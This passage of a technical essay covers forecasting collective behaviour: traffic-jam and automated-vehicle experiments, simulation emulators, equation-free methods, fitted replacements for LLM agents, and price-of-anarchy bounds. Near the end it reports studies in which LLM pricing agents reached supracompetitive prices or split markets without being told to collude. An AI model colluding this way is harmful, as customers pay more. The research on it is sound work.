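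In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) looked for the density at which jams begin by varying the number of cars from 10 to 40 on a 314-metre circle inside the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium. Students drove identical cars with a target speed of 30 km/h while a laser scanner recorded their positions. In the sessions that the team analysed, traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, and jams appeared with 28 or more. With 28 to 30 cars, both free and jammed flow occurred, which suggests that free flow at these densities can last for a while before it breaks down.

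The threshold was therefore between 80 and 89 cars per kilometre, compared with about 25 on Japanese expressways. But expressway cars were moving three times as fast, and Tadaki and colleagues argue that they need three times the gap, which makes the two figures roughly consistent.

On the first day of the experiment, drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not become more uneven as the number of cars rose, even with 30 or 35 cars. The team kept only the warm-up sessions from that day. Leaving out data after seeing them weakens the evidence for a precise threshold. But the model would predict the first day's result if cautious drivers adjust their speed less sharply to the gap, since a flatter curve relating speed to gap makes even flow more stable.

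Tadaki and colleagues found the threshold from the measurements alone, so their result confirms that a critical density exists but not that the optimal velocity model predicts its value correctly. Members of the same group later tested the model more closely by fitting the speed-gap curve to data from the circuit experiments and rescaling it to motorway speeds. The critical density they calculated agreed with observations of motorway traffic.

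### Damping the waves with one car

The derivation also suggests that one car can remedy these jams by holding a steady speed, whatever the car in front does. That car passes no changes in speed on to the car behind, so on a circular road every disturbance eventually reaches it and stops.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circle. They told the drivers to close any gap that opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. Once waves appeared, one car switched to steadier driving. In experiment A, a computer held it at a set speed whenever that was safe. In experiment B, a trained driver did the same by hand, and in experiment C, a computer calculated the speed from the car's recent average speed.

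| Change after control began | A: computer, set speed | B: trained driver | C: computer, own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of speeds (standard deviation) | −80.8% | −49.5% | −54.7% |
| Fuel consumption | −42.5% | −22.1% | −28.1% |
| Cars passing per hour | +14.1% | +9.8% | −2.5% |

These figures somewhat overstate the method's effect, because they compare the first period with waves with the best period under control. Experiment A provides better evidence that the controlled car caused the change. The waves almost vanished at a set speed of 7.5 metres per second. They returned at 8 metres per second, when the set speed was higher than the speed of the traffic, weakened again at 7.5, and came back after the driver took over.

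### The Interstate 24 test

By the same reasoning, the steady car should have only a limited benefit on an open road. Small disturbances start to grow again from one driver to the next behind it, so waves should reappear some distance back.

In November 2022, the CIRCLES project put 100 automated cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) called it the largest experiment with automated vehicles on an open highway at the time. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), the aim was to reduce the energy wasted in stop-and-go waves. A central planner suggested speeds, and a controller in each car decided how to follow them safely.

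*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements for one of these cars, which used its own control method. The researchers used 276 roadside cameras to track the surrounding traffic as the car passed through a wave. Speed variance was 52% lower among vehicles up to 400 metres behind the car than among those up to 1,400 metres in front. Waves reappeared about 600 metres behind the car, and among all vehicles up to 1,400 metres behind, the variance was 5% higher than in front.

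The return of the waves fits the theory. The size of the effect is less certain because it comes from one car and one wave, and traffic behind the car might have differed from traffic in front for other reasons. Hayat and colleagues did compare the car's lane with another that had no automated car, where the waves continued through the same stretch.

The project aimed to improve the energy efficiency of motorway traffic by at least 10%, according to *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025). A reduction in speed variance behind one car does not show that the fleet achieved this. Energy estimates also depend on how accurately a model converts each vehicle's movements into fuel use, so the project tested its models against real vehicles in a laboratory. Smoother traffic can still be congested. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the project, said in Temple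 University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that the cars "will not eliminate congestion".

### Kerner's objection

*Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014) reports that some traffic engineers believed bottlenecks cause every jam, including phantom jams, whose causes nobody had looked hard enough to find. Experiments on circular tracks refute this as a general claim, but they don't settle a different objection from the physicist Boris Kerner.

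Kerner's three-phase theory divides congested traffic into synchronized flow, in which cars are slower but many still get through, and wide moving jams. *Common Traffic Congestion Features studied in USA, UK, and Germany* (2010) presents the view that real traffic breaks down by changing from free flow to synchronized flow, and that moving jams develop later, within the synchronized flow. If so, models in which free flow turns directly into jams get the initial breakdown wrong.

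Kerner also rejects the single speed-gap curve. In his theory, drivers in synchronized flow can keep a steady speed at many different gaps, so the possible steady states fill an area on a graph of flow against density. *Moment analysis of highway-traffic clearance distribution* (2017) explains that a road then has no single capacity at which traffic breaks down. The stability condition would also not apply in this phase, because there would be no single slope to compare with the driver's sensitivity.

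Martin Schönhof and Dirk Helbing replied that free flow can turn directly into a jam. They pointed to a "boomerang effect", in which a small disturbance moves forwards with the traffic, grows, and then travels back as a jam. *Effect of Driver Behavior on Spatiotemporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks* (2010) defends Kerner's theory against this criticism. Other researchers have proposed five congested states instead of two, and *Fundamental theorems of traffic flow* (2022) considers the matter unresolved.

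The experiments support the optimal velocity model on a single-lane circle, but the circle had no slip road where vehicles merge. If Kerner is right about motorways, traffic could break down near a slip road at a lower density than the stability condition predicts, and a planner who relied on that condition could miss it.

### Which questions the driver rule answers

The stability condition gives the densities at which a tiny disturbance will break up smooth flow. It also shows whether some interventions, such as adding a steady car or making drivers react faster, make the flow more or less stable. Other questions can't be answered from this condition alone.

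Traffic that recovers from light braking may still jam after hard braking. Igarashi and Itoh show in *Bifurcation Phenomena in Optimal Velocity Model for Traffic Flows* that uniform flow and a stable jam can both occur at the same density, so the outcome depends on the starting state. *Analytical Calculation of Critical Perturbation Amplitudes and Critical Densities* (2008) calculates how large a disturbance must be to cause a jam, but only for a simplified speed-gap curve and simple kinds of disturbance.

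Bando and colleagues needed a simulation to find that cars end up with gaps of 0.323 in jams and 3.677 elsewhere. On their circuit of 200 units, 50 of the 100 cars ended up in jams, whether the run began with 30, 50 or 70 cars jammed. Once the two gaps are known, the number of jammed cars on circuits of other lengths can be found by arithmetic. If n of 100 cars on a circuit of 150 units are in jams, then 0.323n + 3.677(100 − n) = 150, and n is about 65. A separate simulation gave the same number.

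The number of jams is harder to predict. At an average gap of 2, the fastest-growing ripple repeats every seven or eight cars, which suggests about 13 jams among 100 cars, but the simulation ended with four. Komatsu and Sasa, in *A Kink Soliton Characterizing Traffic Congestion*, derived the shape of a jam mathematically, without simulation, for conditions in which uniform flow is only just unstable.

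A jam's start time depends on drivers' small errors, which nobody can measure fully in advance. In the same example, the fastest ripple doubles in size about every nine units of time, so a disturbance one thousandth as large delays the jam by about 90 units. In Stern and colleagues' three experiments, the first wave appeared after 55, 79 and 161 seconds, although the set-ups were almost the same.

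Using the condition requires measuring the drivers' curve and sensitivity first. For Japanese motorways, Bando and colleagues used a sensitivity of 2.0 per second and a curve whose steepest slope is 1.44 per second. Evenly spaced traffic is then unstable at gaps between about 18 and 32 metres, or densities of 31 to 56 cars per kilometre. With the same curve and a sensitivity of 2.9 per second, it would be stable at every density.

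## Emulators and equation-free methods

The stability condition for traffic is derived from a one-line driver rule. Many agent-based models have rules far too long for such a derivation, and a single run can take minutes or hours. A forecaster can still run such a model a limited number of times and infer the results of other runs. One way is to build an emulator, or surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute and approximates how the simulation's outputs depend on its inputs. Equation-free methods instead use very short runs to estimate how fast the macro outcome is changing.

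### Building an emulator

Angione, Silverman and Yaneske (2022), in *Using machine learning as a surrogate model for agent-based simulations*, emulated a model of British families who care for relatives. It has ten inputs, such as the retirement age, and its output is the cost of social care per person in 2050. A run takes several minutes. Trying only three values of each input in every combination would require 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, or nearly seven months of computing at five minutes a run. An emulator needs far fewer:

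1. Choose input settings that cover the whole range evenly. A Latin hypercube, for example, divides each input's range into as many slices as there are settings and uses every slice once. Angione and colleagues used a similar design, with between 200 and 1,600 settings.
2. Run the model at each setting. If chance affects the output, repeat each setting, so that real differences between settings stand out from random variation. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) describes using 20 or more repeats.
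3. Fit a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process or a neural network, to the results.
4. Compare its predictions with runs that played no part in the fitting. Angione and colleagues set aside 20% of their runs for this.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar settings give similar outputs, and it attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Suppose there has been only one run, and its output was y above the expected average. At a setting a distance d away, a standard version predicts an output ρy above the average, with a standard deviation of s√(1 − ρ²), where

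ρ = e^(−d²/(2ℓ²)).

s is the typical variation in the output, and ℓ is the distance over which outputs stay similar. The uncertainty is zero at the run's own setting, rises to 0.47s at a distance of ℓ/2, and reaches 0.99s at 2ℓ, where the run gives almost no information. With many runs, the nearest ones count most. The held-out runs also test these uncertainties, since about 95% of them should fall within the emulator's 95% intervals.

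In Angione and colleagues' comparison, the Gaussian process had a mean squared error of 4.28 with 200 runs and 0.33 with 800, but 37.02 with 1,600. The neural network's error fell from 0.97 with 200 runs to 0.19 with 1,600. Angione and colleagues explain that a Gaussian process smooths over sudden jumps in a model's output. This explains poor predictions near a jump, but it is unlikely to explain a hundredfold increase in error when the number of runs doubled, so a problem with the fitting may have contributed. The neural network took much longer to train and doesn't provide uncertainties automatically.

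### A malaria model with 160,000 runs

Mondal, Anirudh and Selvaraj (2025), in *Multitask deep learning for the emulation and calibration*, emulated EMOD, a malaria model that simulates infections in individual people and the life cycle of mosquitoes. They varied seven inputs that describe human immunity. For each of eight African sites, they ran 2,000 combinations of these inputs ten times each, for a total of 160,000 runs.

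They trained a neural network to predict results such as the share of each age group that is infected. On outputs scaled from 0 to 1, its mean squared error on held-out data was between 0.006 and 0.008, so a typical error was 8% or 9% of the scale. Once trained, the network was several orders of magnitude faster than EMOD. Finding a good design for it took about eight hours on one graphics processor. Training it on only 40–50% of the runs would have worked about equally well.

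To find the immunity inputs that best matched field data, Mondal and colleagues started from 1,000 random guesses and improved each one step by step. If every guess took 200 steps, the search would need 1.6 million emulator predictions across the eight sites, ten times the number of training runs. When they then ran EMOD itself with the best inputs, it matched some field data well but did noticeably worse for parasite levels in children, especially at the Nigerian sites. They suspect that children need different immunity inputs or that EMOD describes their immunity incompletely, and a more accurate emulator would fix neither problem.

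### The equation-free cycle

Kevrekidis, Gear and colleagues, in *Equation-Free Multiscale Computation*, a paper from 2003, consider systems for which an equation for the macro variables should exist but nobody can write it down. Their method gets the information that the equation would have provided from short simulations. One cycle has four steps:

1. Build a population that matches the chosen macro variables ("lifting").
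2. Run it briefly.
3. Measure the macro variables again ("restricting"), averaging over several copies if necessary.
4. Project the measured trend forward, then build a new population to match the result.

One example is the spreading habit from the mean-field section, with β = 1.5 and γ = 1 per day. The simulation starts with a share of 10%, with the habit assigned at random to 1,000 of 10,000 agents. After a tenth of a day, the share averages 10.35%. Extrapolating that rate of increase to the end of the day gives 13.5%. Simulating the full day would give an average of 13.8%.

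The measurement is noisy, however. In a tenth of a day, about 135 agents adopt the habit and 100 drop it, so the net gain is 35, with a standard deviation of about 15. Projecting to the end of the day multiplies this error by ten, to 1.5 percentage points. Averaging ten copies would reduce it to about 0.5 points, but ten runs of a tenth of a day take as much computation as simulating the whole day. Running the copies simultaneously on different processors takes less time but the same total computation. With a million agents, a single copy would be accurate to about 0.15 points, so the method would save computation.

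Lifting also has to fill in details that the macro variables don't specify. If agents contact only their neighbours, those with the habit usually form clusters, but lifting scatters them at random, so the habit spreads too fast at first. Kevrekidis and colleagues run the simulation until such details have "healed" before measuring the trend. This works if the clusters form much faster than the overall share changes. Otherwise the forecaster needs another macro variable, such as the share of neighbouring pairs in which both agents have the habit. Researchers are still developing the projection step, as in *Generalised projective integration scheme in equation-free multiscale modelling* (2026).

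### Steady states that ordinary runs never reach

The method's greatest advantage is in finding unstable steady states. Suppose that short runs starting with 40% of agents active end at 38% on average, while runs starting at 50% end at 53%. Linear interpolation between these changes, −2 and +3 points, gives an estimated steady state at 44%, which more short runs near that value would refine. An ordinary run would never settle there, because populations on either side move away from it. The forecaster needs this number because it separates populations whose activity will rise from those whose activity will fall.

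Unstable states also help to locate tipping points. In *Data-driven macroscopic dynamics of complex networks using Topological Data Analysis*, Spiliotis, Sönnerborn and colleagues (2026) studied 10,000 agents on a random network who tend to follow the majority of their contacts, with some randomness. At a randomness of 0.23, the population settles at either high or low activity, depending on where it starts. At 0.25, it always ends up at low activity. Between these values, the stable high-activity state meets an unstable state and both disappear. An equation-free calculation can follow the two states until they meet. Ordinary simulation runs show only the stable state, and a chance fluctuation may push the population out of it before the tipping point is reached.

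Unstable states are harder to verify. *Implicit Methods for Equation-Free Analysis* (2013), which applies the method to traffic models, compares the stable states with direct simulations but notes that this is impossible for the unstable ones. An indirect test would be to start runs slightly above and below the calculated state and check that they separate.

### Tipping points from learned equations

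Fabiani, Evangelou and colleagues (2024), in *Task-oriented machine learning surrogates for tipping points of agent-based models*, combined the two approaches by training neural networks to act as the missing macro equation. One of their models has 50,000 traders. Good and bad news pushes each trader's mood up or down, and a trader buys or sells when it reaches a limit. Purchases make good news arrive faster, and above a certain strength of imitation everyone rushes to buy. The other model is an epidemic among 10,000 people on a random network, in which recovery becomes less likely as more people are infected. The researchers compared several estimates of the tipping points:

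| Method | Traders: strength of imitation | Epidemic: infection probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equation derived on paper | 41.90 | 0.166 |
| Equation-free calculation | 45.60 | 0.289 |
| Learned equation for the distribution of moods, or for the shares infected and susceptible | 45.77 | 0.304 |
| Learned equation for one variable, with random noise | 45.77 | 0.294 |

Direct simulations put the traders' tipping point at about 45.5. For the epidemic, the mean-field approximation gives a value more than 40% too low. The learned equations are much more accurate but need a lot of data. In an earlier version, *Tasks Makyth Models*, Fabiani, Evangelou and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 starting states at each of 41 strengths of imitation for the distribution of moods.

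### Replacing LLM agents with fitted rules

In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Igor Itkin follows Baumann and Starnini in fitting a simple model to the individual agent rather than the whole population. Itkin takes the prompts from an existing simulation, collects a few hundred to a few thousand answers from a language model, and fits a rule with 2 to 12 parameters to them. A laptop can then simulate a large population. The main example is EconAgent, a simulated economy in which LLM agents decide each month whether to work and how much to spend. Itkin replaces these agents with a 12-parameter rule fitted to 6,000 answers from the language model DeepSeek, which cost $0.67 in total.

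A modeller can simplify further by treating the whole population as one average agent. If all agents see the same signal, such as the national inflation rate, the only error is random variation, which shrinks with the square root of the population size. If they see different signals, there can also be an error that does not shrink as the population grows. Suppose agents who see a signal s spend a share s² of their income, and each agent is equally likely to see 0.4 or 0.6. They spend 16% or 36%, which averages 26%. An average agent who sees 0.5 would spend 25%, which is one percentage point too low.

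It arises because the response is curved. For small differences between signals, the lasting error m is about half the curvature of the response times the variance of the signals. If individual responses have variance v, the random error in the average of N agents is about √(v/N). The two errors are equal at

N* = v/m².

In the example, individual responses have a standard deviation of ten points and the lasting error is one point, so N* is 100. Adding agents beyond that number barely improves the forecast.

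For the rules fitted to DeepSeek's answers, Itkin calculated that N* was about 29 for the decision to work and 25,000 for spending. In simulations with private signals, the error for work was flat between 100 and 3,200 agents, while the error for spending kept falling. The populations were too small to test the limit of 25,000. Itkin found the explanation for the work decision only after two of five advance predictions had failed. Another way of estimating its limit also gave 140 instead of 29, so the figures are rough. When all members of a community see the same distorted signal, the number of communities determines how well errors average out, so a million agents in five communities do no better than five agents.

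Itkin also checked whether EconAgent's best-known results depend on what its agents decide. The simulation had reproduced Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, with a correlation of −0.92. When Itkin had the agents decide whether to work by tossing a coin, the correlation was −0.998. EconAgent calculates output almost directly from the number of agents working, so the pattern is an accounting identity, and reproducing it isn't evidence that the agents behave realistically.

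The Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to fall when unemployment rises, does depend on behaviour. EconAgent's published correlation was −0.62. Rules fitted to DeepSeek's answers gave −0.43 when it answered immediately and −0.73 when the prompt asked it to reason first. When the prompt described the same inflation figure more dramatically, the correlation for immediate answers was +0.04. A close match with the published number may therefore depend heavily on the choice of prompt.

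### Where the inference fails

A forecast can fail because the macro variables leave out something important. If half of the communities hold one extreme opinion and half hold the opposite one, the average is neutral, and a population built from that average might consist entirely of moderates. Itkin had this problem with AgentSociety, a simulated city, and had to track pairs of agents and their memories to reproduce its polarisation. Allowing more time for healing does not always help. *Convergence of equation-free methods in the case of finite time scale separation* (2017) describes a particle model with a heat bath in which it brings no improvement.

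Emulators are also unreliable outside the range of their training runs. Mondal and colleagues' network was less accurate at sites missing from its training data, even when it was given local transmission rates. It produced no estimate of uncertainty to mark those predictions as doubtful, whereas a Gaussian process produces one that increases far from its training runs.

Rare events are hard to predict even within the fitted range. Fabiani and colleagues used their one-variable equation to estimate how long the market stays calm before chance sets off a bubble. Just below the tipping point, at an imitation strength of 45.25, the equation gave an average of 84 time units, compared with 434 in the full model. For the epidemic, the estimate was 348 instead of 1,309. They attribute the discrepancies to small errors in the tipping point, because waiting times change exponentially with the distance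 from it. Reducing the imitation strength by 3% raised the equation's average from 84 to 481. But the equation's tipping point was slightly higher than the equation-free estimate, which by itself should make the predicted waits too long, not too short. The equation may also have overestimated the random fluctuations.

All these methods assume the agent rules stay the same. If a company updates the language model behind its agents, or the agents learn from experience, the fitted rules may no longer apply. Angione and colleagues advise returning to the original simulation to test new assumptions or data. Even with fixed rules, errors can accumulate. Suppose each step multiplies the error by L and then adds a new error of at most e. After T steps, the total error is at most e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1). If L = 0.9, the total never exceeds 10e, but if L = 1.1, it can exceed 1,100e after 50 steps.

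### How much simulation remains

None of these methods avoids simulation in the strictest sense, which would mean not running the model at all. Itkin's method comes closest because it never runs the original population of LLM agents, but it usually simulates simpler agents in their place.

In the looser sense, both methods avoid a full-scale run of the case being predicted. An emulator relies on full runs at other settings, and an equation-free calculation simulates only short stretches of a long history.

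Whether these methods save computation depends on how many forecasts someone needs. For one forecast of malaria at one setting, running EMOD takes far less computation than training an emulator on 160,000 runs. Fabiani and colleagues' equation simulated 10,000 waiting times in 34 minutes, compared with 18.6 days for the full model. But for this comparison they ran the equation at an imitation strength of 43.75, where its waiting times resembled the full model's at 45.25. A forecaster without the full model's results would not have known to make that adjustment.

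Itkin's method can save computation even on a single forecast. If 1,000 LLM agents each make one decision a month for 20 years, the simulation needs 240,000 answers from a language model, while fitting the replacement rule takes a few thousand.

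## Guarantees from game theory

Unlike emulators and equation-free methods, game theory can sometimes put a bound on how bad a collective outcome will be, without simulating the agents or specifying their rules. The bound requires only that each agent does reasonably well for itself.

### Equilibrium and regret

A game consists of agents, the actions open to each, and a cost for each agent that depends on what everyone does. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could lower its cost by changing only its own action. If agents choose at random, the same condition applies to their average costs.

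Agents may never reach an equilibrium. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 proof that, for some games, no learning process leads to the Nash equilibria from every starting point. A weaker assumption than equilibrium is that agents have low regret. An agent's regret is how much better it would have done by always playing the single best action in hindsight, given what the others did. If a driver's commute averaged 40 minutes last year and the motorway would have averaged 35, the driver's regret is at least five minutes a day.

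A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no agent could lower its average loss by committing to one action in advance. When every agent's average regret approaches zero, the frequencies of the combinations they play come arbitrarily close to such equilibria, even if the agents keep changing their actions.

*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example that could describe four agents and six servers, where a server's delay equals its number of users. If each agent has its own server, every delay is 1. Suppose instead that the agents always use either servers 1, 3 and 5 or servers 2, 4 and 6, with two agents sharing a server, and that they cycle through all such arrangements equally often. Their average delay is then 1.5. An agent that always used server 1 while the others kept cycling would also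 average 1.5, because it would share with an average of one other agent half the time and with none the other half. The same holds for every server, so no agent has any regret, even though three servers are empty at any given time.

### Pigou's two roads

The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In the standard example, which Arthur Pigou described in 1920, many drivers travel from a suburb to a railway station by one of two roads. The wide road always takes one hour, while the narrow road takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it.

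The narrow road is never slower, so in equilibrium everyone takes it and the journey lasts an hour. If only a share x took it, the average journey would last

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x² hours.

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) explains that no road network has a higher price of anarchy if delays increase linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

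The ratio can reach 5/2 when a single agent is large enough to affect delays. Suppose three agents each have a database and a processor, and every machine's delay equals its number of users. An agent can do its job with its own two machines, or with both of the other agents' databases and the next agent's processor. Each agent's total delay is 2 if they all use their own machines. If they all use the others' machines, each database has two users and each processor has one, so each agent's delay is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. An agent that switched back alone would be the third user of its database and the second user of its processor. Its delay would still be 3 + 2 = 5, so the worse arrangement is an equilibrium.

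### Roughgarden's smoothness condition

Let Cᵢ(s) be agent i's cost when the agents play the combination of actions s, and let C(s) be the total. Write (s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for the combination in which agent i alone has switched to its action in another combination, s*. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every s and s*,

Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λC(s*) + μC(s).

The left side adds up the cost each agent would incur if it alone switched to its part of s*. The condition limits how much the other agents' current behaviour can raise that total.

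Now suppose that the agents play many rounds. Let C̄ be the average total cost per round, let R be the sum of the agents' average regrets, and let s* be the best possible outcome. By the definition of regret, agent i's average cost exceeds what it would have paid by always playing s*ᵢ by no more than its average regret. Adding this up over all agents gives

C̄ ≤ (average over rounds of Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)) + R.

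Applying the smoothness condition in every round gives

C̄ ≤ λC(s*) + μC̄ + R.

If μ is less than 1, rearranging gives

C̄ ≤ [λ/(1 − μ)] C(s*) + R/(1 − μ).

If agents have low regret, the group's total cost is therefore at most slightly more than λ/(1 − μ) times that of the best outcome. The derivation does not depend on how the agents learn or the sequence of actions they choose.

In a congestion game, agents choose among shared resources, such as roads or servers, whose costs depend on how many agents use them. With linear costs, these games are smooth for λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, which gives a factor of 5/2. To see why, take a resource whose cost per user equals its number of users, with z users now and y users in the best outcome. Each of those y agents, switching alone, would find at most z + 1 users there, so together they would pay at most y(z + 1). For whole numbers,

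y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

Since y² and z² are the resource's total costs in the best and current outcomes, summing over all resources gives the smoothness condition. The example with databases and processors shows that no smaller factor holds for every such game.

The guarantee weakens gradually if agents make mistakes. If each agent's cost is up to 10% higher than it would be with its best alternative, the factor rises from 2.5 to about 2.9. If an agent's cost can be three times as high as with its best alternative, these values of λ and μ give no bound.

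Similar results exist for other games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) covers bidders who take part in many simple auctions at once and value each extra item less than the last. The best allocation is then worth at most about 1.58 times as much as the equilibrium one. But some games are not smooth, such as those in which agents build a communication network by paying for links. One agent's switch could cut the network in two, and Roughgarden notes that models often treat this as an infinite cost.

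### Bounded costs on an undecidable path

A guarantee about payoffs can hold even when nobody can predict the path of play. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, studied replicator dynamics, a continuous-time learning process in which the proportional growth rate of an action's probability equals the action's payoff minus the average payoff. They proved that, in some two-player games with a fixed table of payoffs, this process can carry out any computation.

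The proof starts from a Turing-complete system of polynomial equations in 18 variables and converts it into a payoff table. The path of play enters a particular region if and only if the simulated program halts. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can decide for every starting point whether play will ever reach that region.

These games have a simple form but may have to be very large. The proof guarantees only that a table with at most about 10¹⁷ actions is enough, although Andrade and colleagues expect that far fewer would do. They left open whether the result also holds for learning in separate rounds. They also conclude that convergence to equilibrium is undecidable in general, because it is a special case of reaching a region. That conclusion needs its own proof, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable.

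Replicator dynamics has bounded total regret in every game, so its average regret approaches zero. If the game is smooth, Roughgarden's bound therefore applies whatever path play takes. The two results are consistent because Roughgarden's bound limits the average cost, while the other result concerns whether play ever enters a certain region.

We can know the cost of every outcome of a game to within 10% and still be unable to decide whether play will reach a given region. To construct such a game, we can take one of these undecidable games, treat low payoffs as high costs, and add the same fixed cost to every action. Replicator dynamics depends only on differences between actions, so the path does not change, and whether it reaches the region remains undecidable. If the fixed cost is large enough, all costs lie between, say, 10 and 11.

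A forecaster can also learn where play will end up if the game is small enough to write out as a full payoff table. Hakim and colleagues look for sink equilibria, which are sets of outcomes that play cannot leave if agents switch actions one at a time and never switch to one that is worse for them. A computer can find these sets in time roughly proportional to the size of the table. But a table for 30 agents with two actions each has over a billion entries per agent, and for some games with a shorter description, finding the sink equilibria is PSPACE-complete.

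### Drivers who learn too fast

Roughgarden's bound is useful only if agents achieve low regret within a reasonable time. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a case where they do not. Drivers choose between two roads whose delays are proportional to their traffic. The equilibrium is also the best outcome, so the price of anarchy is 1.

The drivers learn by a standard method called multiplicative weights. After each day, they multiply the probability of taking each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of that road's delay, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The learning rate ε determines how strongly they react. Let b be the equilibrium share of drivers on the first road and N the number of drivers, and choose units in which one extra driver on each road adds a total of 1 to the two delays. If a share x takes the first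 road today, tomorrow's share is

x / [x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))], with a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)).

Close to the equilibrium, each day multiplies the distance from b by 1 − ab(1 − b). This factor falls below −1 when

a > 2/(b(1 − b)).

Drivers then overshoot the equilibrium by more each day, because they all leave the crowded road together.

Suppose the roads are identical, each driver adds half a second to a road's delay, and the learning rate is 1%. The threshold a = 8 then corresponds to about 800 drivers. With 1,000 drivers, the share on the first road ends up alternating between about 14% and 86%, and the average delay is 378 seconds, compared with 250 for an even split. With 2,000 drivers, almost everyone takes the same road each day, and the average delay is nearly twice the best possible.

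If the roads differ, traffic becomes chaotic once the population is large enough. The long-run average share on each road still equals its equilibrium value, so a forecaster could predict average traffic perfectly but still badly underestimate the delays.

This does not contradict the smoothness theorem, because the drivers have high regret. In the example with 1,000 drivers, a driver who always took the same road would have averaged a delay of 250 seconds, so the average regret is 128 seconds a day.

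Lowering the learning rate to 0.1% raises the threshold to about 8,000 drivers. If the rate keeps shrinking, average regret eventually disappears. But Chotibut and colleagues argue that this could take impractically long, since the guaranteed limit on regret is proportional to the largest possible delay, which grows with the population. If the population also keeps growing, even slowly, the instability can last forever. They cite simulations in which 20 devices choosing among three wireless networks failed to settle.

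Drivers could instead divide every delay by the largest possible delay before learning from it. With a learning rate of 1%, the traffic in this example would then settle for any number of drivers, although the distance from an even split would take 138 days to halve. Chotibut and colleagues object that such scaling makes regret look small by measuring it relative to the worst possible delay. This is a serious problem if the worst delay is hundreds of times the best one, but in this example it is only twice the best.

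### When agents gain at others' expense

The price of anarchy depends on whose costs it includes. Suppose two sellers with no production costs face 100 customers, who buy from the cheaper seller if the price is at most $10 and split evenly if the prices are equal. If both sellers charge $10, each earns $500 per round. Their combined profit is as high as possible, so this outcome would rank best on a measure that counts only the sellers, even though customers pay the most they are willing to.

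Low regret would rule out this arrangement. A seller would have earned $900 per round by charging $9 against a rival who always charged $10, so each seller's regret is at least $400 per round. But regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, and in practice the rival might retaliate. Suppose a price cut earns $900 once and then starts a price war that eliminates all later profits. If a seller values each round's profit at δ times the previous round's, keeping the price high is worth 500/(1 − δ), which exceeds 900 when δ is above 4/9. Sellers who care enough about the future therefore have a reason to accept high regret, and the guarantee does not apply to them.

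According to *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026), the idea that independent pricing algorithms might learn to sustain supracompetitive prices (prices above the competitive level) emerged around 2015. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that programs learning by trial and error can reach such prices when they compete repeatedly (discussed in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026). Fish and colleagues then found that LLM agents did the same without instructions to collude.

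Agents can also restrict competition without fixing a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which LLM agents with memory ran firms and chose how much of several products to sell. The firms divided the market, each specialising in certain products, although they could not communicate directly.

Such arrangements may be less stable among dissimilar agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most studies used identical or nearly identical agents, and argues that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. In the example above, a seller with δ = 0.9 would keep the price at $10, but one with δ = 0.3 would undercut, because keeping the price would be worth only 500/0.7, or about $714.

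### Do LLM agents fit the theory?

Research on LLM agents gives no general reason to assume low regret. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found that agents tended to cooperate in two games when they had the opportunity, but they cite other studies that found behaviour closer to random choice. They also acknowledge that their own results depend on the prompt and the model. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports that agents guided only by a prompt struggle to reach stable outcomes, especially when the equilibrium requires random choices. None of these findings is a direct measure of regret, since agents can have low regret without reaching a stable outcome, as the server example shows.

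Developers could train for low regret directly. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) presents a training objective based on a model's largest regret over possible sequences of losses. Such training would help in routing, but a pricing agent whose owner wants high profits might do better by anticipating rivals' retaliation.

Better reasoning has a similar drawback. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that agents can eventually approach a Nash equilibrium of a repeated game if they infer their opponents' strategies and plan ahead. However, keeping prices high under threat of a price war can be such an equilibrium, and customers would pay more if the agents converged to it.

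Market designers instead assume that agents report their preferences truthfully when lying cannot help them. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested this assumption in simulated markets for jobs, high-school places and nursery places. One mechanism was deferred acceptance, in which applicants apply to their favourite option first. Each employer or school provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice. Applicants cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, a property called strategy-proofness.

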